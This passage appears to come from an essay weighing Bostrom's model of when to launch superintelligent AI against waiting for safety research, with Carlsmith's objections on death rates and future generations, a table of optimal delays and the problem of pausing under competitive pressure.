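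This compares launching now with never launching, but if safety research gradually lowers the risk, it may be better to wait. In Bostrom's simplest model, waiting is better as long as each extra year saves more people from a catastrophe than die of other causes in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m − n)/(m + s), where m is the yearly death rate now, n is the death rate after launch, and s is the rate at which the risk is falling. With m at 1/40, n at 1/1,400 and a risk that falls by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%, so if the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is only eight months.

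The result depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which Carlsmith considers much too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives nearly the same rate. The 2.5% rate is higher because his model spreads deaths evenly, while most people alive today will die decades from now. Using 0.75% in the same formula gives much longer delays.

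| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay, 2.5% die each year | Best delay, 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

All these delays assume an initial risk of 20%. The 11-year figure is somewhat too high, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But on Bostrom's own assumptions, it seems a delay of several years could be in these people's interest if safety research makes steady progress. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

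Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Carlsmith thinks that ignoring them in an overall judgment would be a glaring moral omission. If the goal is for humanity to survive, the drawback of waiting is the yearly risk that some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation for good. Carlsmith puts this risk at about 0.1%. With that figure, the same formula gives an optimal wait of about 29 years if the risk from AI falls by 10% a year. That is too long to take literally, because safety research would probably slow down well before then and few agreements would last that long. But it suggests that waiting a few years is easy to justify if people can use the time well. However, AI itself may raise the other risks by making biological weapons easier to build.

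The timing of the pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it, because they can then study the system itself. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause before release ranges from none to 1.3 years. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in many cases finds it best to build the system sooner than would otherwise happen.

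Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 rests on similar reasoning, and both arguments favour late restraint over early. But Bostrom's calculations depend on somebody being able to pause when the time comes. A company with such a system would be under enormous pressure to use it. If its rivals were 6 to 12 months behind, a pause of 1.3 years would use up its whole lead. It might also be tempted to go ahead because it had already promised itself, and everyone else, that it would stop later. To wait safely, it would need an agreement already in place, so even people who want to slow down late have reason to start negotiating early.
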